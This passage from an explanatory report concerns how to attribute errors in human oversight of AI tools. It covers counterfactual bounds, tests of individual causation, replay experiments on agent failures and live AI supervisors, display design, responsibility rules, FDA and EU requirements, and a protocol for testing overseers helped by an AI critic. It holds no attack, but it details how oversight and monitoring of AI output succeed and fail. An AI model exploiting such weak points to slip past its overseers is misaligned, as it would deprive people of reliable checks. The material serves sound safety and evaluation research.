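However, no single repair in this example would gain 17.5 points. A manager with untrained staff would gain 15 points from a perfect tool, and one whose staff already used the tool ideally would gain 20. Reporting all four scores lets each manager find the relevant figure. An average is a more useful summary when there are many parts. Including the tool's input and the display, for example, would make four parts, with 24 possible orders of repair.

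The four scores also leave open which repair each case needs. Assuming that no repair ever spoils a right verdict, both of these patterns would produce the scores above:

| What would correct the verdict | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a better tool | 15 | 5 |
| Only a better overseer | 10 | 0 |
| Either one alone | 0 | 10 |
| Only both together | 5 | 15 |
| Total errors | 30 | 30 |

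Most errors in pattern A have one clear source, but most in pattern B do not, so anyone reviewing those one by one would have to attribute them arbitrarily to the tool or the overseer.

Testing a better tool usually requires a new experiment, but developers update their tools too often to run one each time. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use an earlier trial to calculate a range for a new tool's effect. They assume that a right output never leads to a worse result than a wrong one. They also assume that people trust a more accurate tool more, which makes its right outputs more helpful and its wrong ones more harmful.

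Suppose an old tool was right on 800 of 1,000 cases. Overseers reached the right verdict on 700 of those and on 80 of the other 200, for a total of 780. A new tool is right on the same 800 cases and on 100 more, and it repeats the old tool's errors on the last 100. With the old tool, overseers had got 40 right in each of these two groups of 100. On these assumptions, overseers with the new tool would get between 740 and 940 cases right. The total could fall below 780 because people who trusted the new tool more might stop catching its remaining errors.

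If a trial included two tools, researchers can check the assumption about right outputs by comparing how well people did with each tool in the cases where one was right and the other wrong. If people did better with the tool that was wrong, the assumption is false. Zhang and colleagues point out that passing this test does not prove the assumption true.

### Finding the cause of a single wrong verdict

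A hospital reviewing a missed cancer may want to know whether the AI caused that particular error. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes this kind of question, about the causes of effects, from questions about the effects of causes, such as how much a tool changes accuracy on average. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), average effects alone, even from a randomised experiment, cannot answer questions about individual cases.

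Suppose a randomised trial finds that doctors are right in 70 of 100 cases without a tool and 75 of 100 with it. The tool could have corrected five errors and caused none, or corrected 30 and caused 25, and the trial's averages would be the same. In the first scenario, none of the 25 errors that doctors made with the tool was due to it. In the second, all of them were.

If we assume that the tool never turns a right verdict into a wrong one, we can conclude that it caused none of the 25 errors. But this assumption is hard to defend for a tool that makes mistakes, because experiments with seeded errors suggest that wrong outputs sometimes turn right verdicts into wrong ones.

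*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) addresses the same problem for a tool that requires people to choose from a short list of possible answers. It defines harm as a case where someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the tool. If the list omits the right answer, anyone who would have been right alone must now be wrong, so the list caused the error. If the list includes the right answer and the person still chooses a wrong one, whether the tool caused the error depends on what that person would have answered without it.

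Suppose people working alone get 80 of 100 cases right, and the tool's list omits the right answer in five of those. The tool then spoils at least five verdicts. Straitouri and colleagues show that the number is exactly five if removing wrong answers from the list never misleads someone who would otherwise have been right. Nobody can verify that assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. Researchers can test a weaker assumption, that removing wrong answers does not lower people's average accuracy, but it gives only an upper limit on the number of spoiled verdicts. If the list includes the right answer in 15 of the 20 cases that people get wrong alone, that limit is 20.

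For AI agents, researchers can sometimes test a single failure directly. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored a simulated office to its state just before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one proposed by another model, and let the agent continue five times. They also replayed the original action five times as a placebo, to check whether the agent would have recovered anyway. If the agent succeeded four times with the new action and once with the old one, the replacement scored 60 points. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures.

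A high score shows that a different action would have repaired the failure, but the action it replaced may not be the only cause. The researchers also kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered when restarted, so the results may not apply to less predictable failures.

The same project tested whether models could prevent failures as they happened. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed and deducted five points for each intervention, so a supervisor could not score well by interrupting every run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the worst of the five live supervisors. An overseer who can explain an error after being told that a run failed may still be unable to catch it in time.

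### Errors that a display invites

An accurate output can lead many people to the same false conclusion, as the words "normal sinus rhythm" did for some people having heart attacks. Human-factors engineers, who design equipment around how people behave, prefer "use error" to "user error" because it does not assume that the person was at fault. They look first for a change in the design, because everyone who looks at the screen can see a clearer label, while a warning in a manual helps only those who read and remember it.

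Researchers can test the display's effect by replacing it while keeping the tool's output the same. If 30 of 100 people misread a result on the old display and 8 of 100 misread it on a new one, the old display accounts for a net 22 of the errors, even though all of them were also misreadings. The new display must not add information. If only the new display includes the fact that a device cannot detect heart attacks, even an ideal user would do better with it, and the old display's fault may have been leaving that fact out.

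One objection is that this excuses overseers. Checking the software is part of a radiologist's job, and 70 of the 100 people in the example read the old display correctly. If engineers attribute every misreading to the design, overseers may have less reason to be careful.

The usual reply is that finding the best repair is different from deciding who deserves blame. A hospital can hold a careless radiologist responsible and still change the display, because the next radiologist will see the same screen. It can also train a beginner who was not to blame for a mistake. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Blaming the overseer would not fix the design.

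The reply only partly succeeds, because the prospect of blame can also change what people do. It may explain why the radiologists in Bernstein's study raised more false alarms when they thought the AI's result would stay on file. If so, changing how a hospital assigns blame could itself reduce false alarms.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes rules for assigning responsibility when an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. If the AI wrongly decides a case that the person would also have got wrong, the AI and the designers of the referral rule are responsible under these rules, on the grounds that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help. That may be a reasonable standard, but it can assign responsibility for an error that a referral would not have corrected.

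Under their rules, the AI and the designers are also responsible for every error that a person would have avoided by working alone. Read literally, this includes cases where the AI asked for help and the person then followed its misleading output. Training the person might be the best way to fix those errors.

People's intuitions about responsibility are also a poor guide to what needs repair. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants considered harmful mistakes where it was unclear how two teammates shared responsibility. Participants held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Investigators who start by asking who was responsible may therefore scrutinize the overseer too much and the tool too little.

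### What regulators ask for

The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* covers standalone and clinical performance under separate headings. These devices mark possible abnormalities on medical images. A standalone study scores the software's output without a reader, while a clinical study, usually a reader study, measures how well doctors interpret images with the software's help. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives nonbinding recommendations for clinical studies and includes an appendix on sources of bias.

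Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* gives the example of Aorta-CAD, which detected 91.0% of abnormalities and correctly cleared 89.6% of normal images in a standalone test on 5,000 images. These figures measure the tool's errors, while a reader study measures the accuracy of doctors' verdicts. Neither result alone shows how often doctors rejected correct outputs or accepted incorrect ones. If a manufacturer used the same images in both studies and linked the results case by case, it could count how often doctors were right or wrong when the tool was right and when it was wrong, at little extra cost.

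The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and disregard the output when necessary. It also requires suitable interface tools, which places much of the burden on design. But it sets no maximum rate of misreadings and does not specify an experiment, so a provider could show that it supplied clear instructions without showing that anyone understood them.

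These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

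### A protocol for evaluating scalable oversight

Suppose a company wants to know whether people can find flaws in AI-written solutions with an AI critic's help. Several experts should first mark the flaws independently and set aside any solutions they cannot agree on. They should then score the critic's reviews for missed flaws and false objections, which measures its errors before any overseer is involved. Finally, they should write corrected reviews that explain every marked flaw, contain no false objections and match the originals in length and style.

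The company then needs six groups of overseers:

| Overseers | Reviews they see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Errors people make unaided |
| Ordinary | Actual | Performance of the actual pair |
| Ordinary | Corrected | Gain from a better tool |
| Trained | None | Gain in unaided skill from training |
| Trained | Actual | Gain from better overseers |
| Trained | Corrected | Gain from both repairs |

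The company should choose at random which overseers to train. The training should include practice at judging reviews, with the right answers shown afterwards. Trained overseers stand in for the ideal user, though they will fall short of it. Everyone who sees reviews should be told how often the critic has missed flaws and raised false objections in the past. Otherwise, some apparent misreadings will be due to missing information.

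If the groups with corrected reviews see the critic's old record, the comparison isolates the effect of what the reviews contain. If they know that the reviews are now much better, they will probably trust the reviews more, as people might after a real upgrade. A company that wants to predict the effect of an upgrade should include an additional group that is told about the improvement.

Errors should be about as common in the experiment as in real work, so the experiment has to be large. If 5% of solutions are flawed and the critic misses a fifth of those flaws, only 1% of the solutions contain a flaw that it missed. 100 overseers who each judge 200 solutions would produce 20,000 verdicts, but only about 200 on such cases. Making half of the solutions flawed would reduce the verdicts needed to 2,000, but people might become more suspicious, as radiologists apparently did when cancers were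 common. The company could use the smaller experiment to compare many designs and then test the best ones at the realistic error rate.

The critic's natural errors are the best test material. If there are too few, researchers can seed more by removing a correct objection from some reviews and adding a plausible false one to others. The seeded errors should resemble the critic's own. Researchers should report results for natural and seeded errors separately, because a large difference would suggest that the seeded ones were unrealistic.

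For each verdict, the researchers should keep:

- the solution, the critic's review and exactly what the screen showed
- what the overseer opened, searched for or tested, and for how long
- the final verdict, the overseer's confidence and where they thought the flaw was
- for a random half of the cases, a verdict and confidence from before they saw the review

Collecting first verdicts in only half of the cases lets researchers check whether asking for them changes the final ones.

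The researchers should also take a random sample of wrong verdicts and show each case to ten new overseers, five with the original review and five with the corrected one. If one of the five is right with the original and four are right with the correction, a better review would probably help with that case. If most are right with the original, it already contained evidence that an ordinary overseer could use. Five overseers per review are too few to settle any single case, but a sample of 100 cases would show which pattern is more common. Because the overseers are new, this design still can't show what the original overseer would have done with the corrected review.

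Researchers should report the critic's rates of missed flaws and false objections, and all six groups' accuracy on flawed and sound solutions separately. For the groups that saw the actual reviews, researchers should also report the number of verdicts in each of the four combinations of right and wrong, and how often overseers who rejected a flawed solution identified the marked flaw. They should report the gains from a better tool and from better overseers, calculated with each improvement made first, and include margins of error that allow for differences between people and between solutions. They should also report how many solutions the experts set aside, since a method that works only where experts agree may fail on the harder questions for which people need it.
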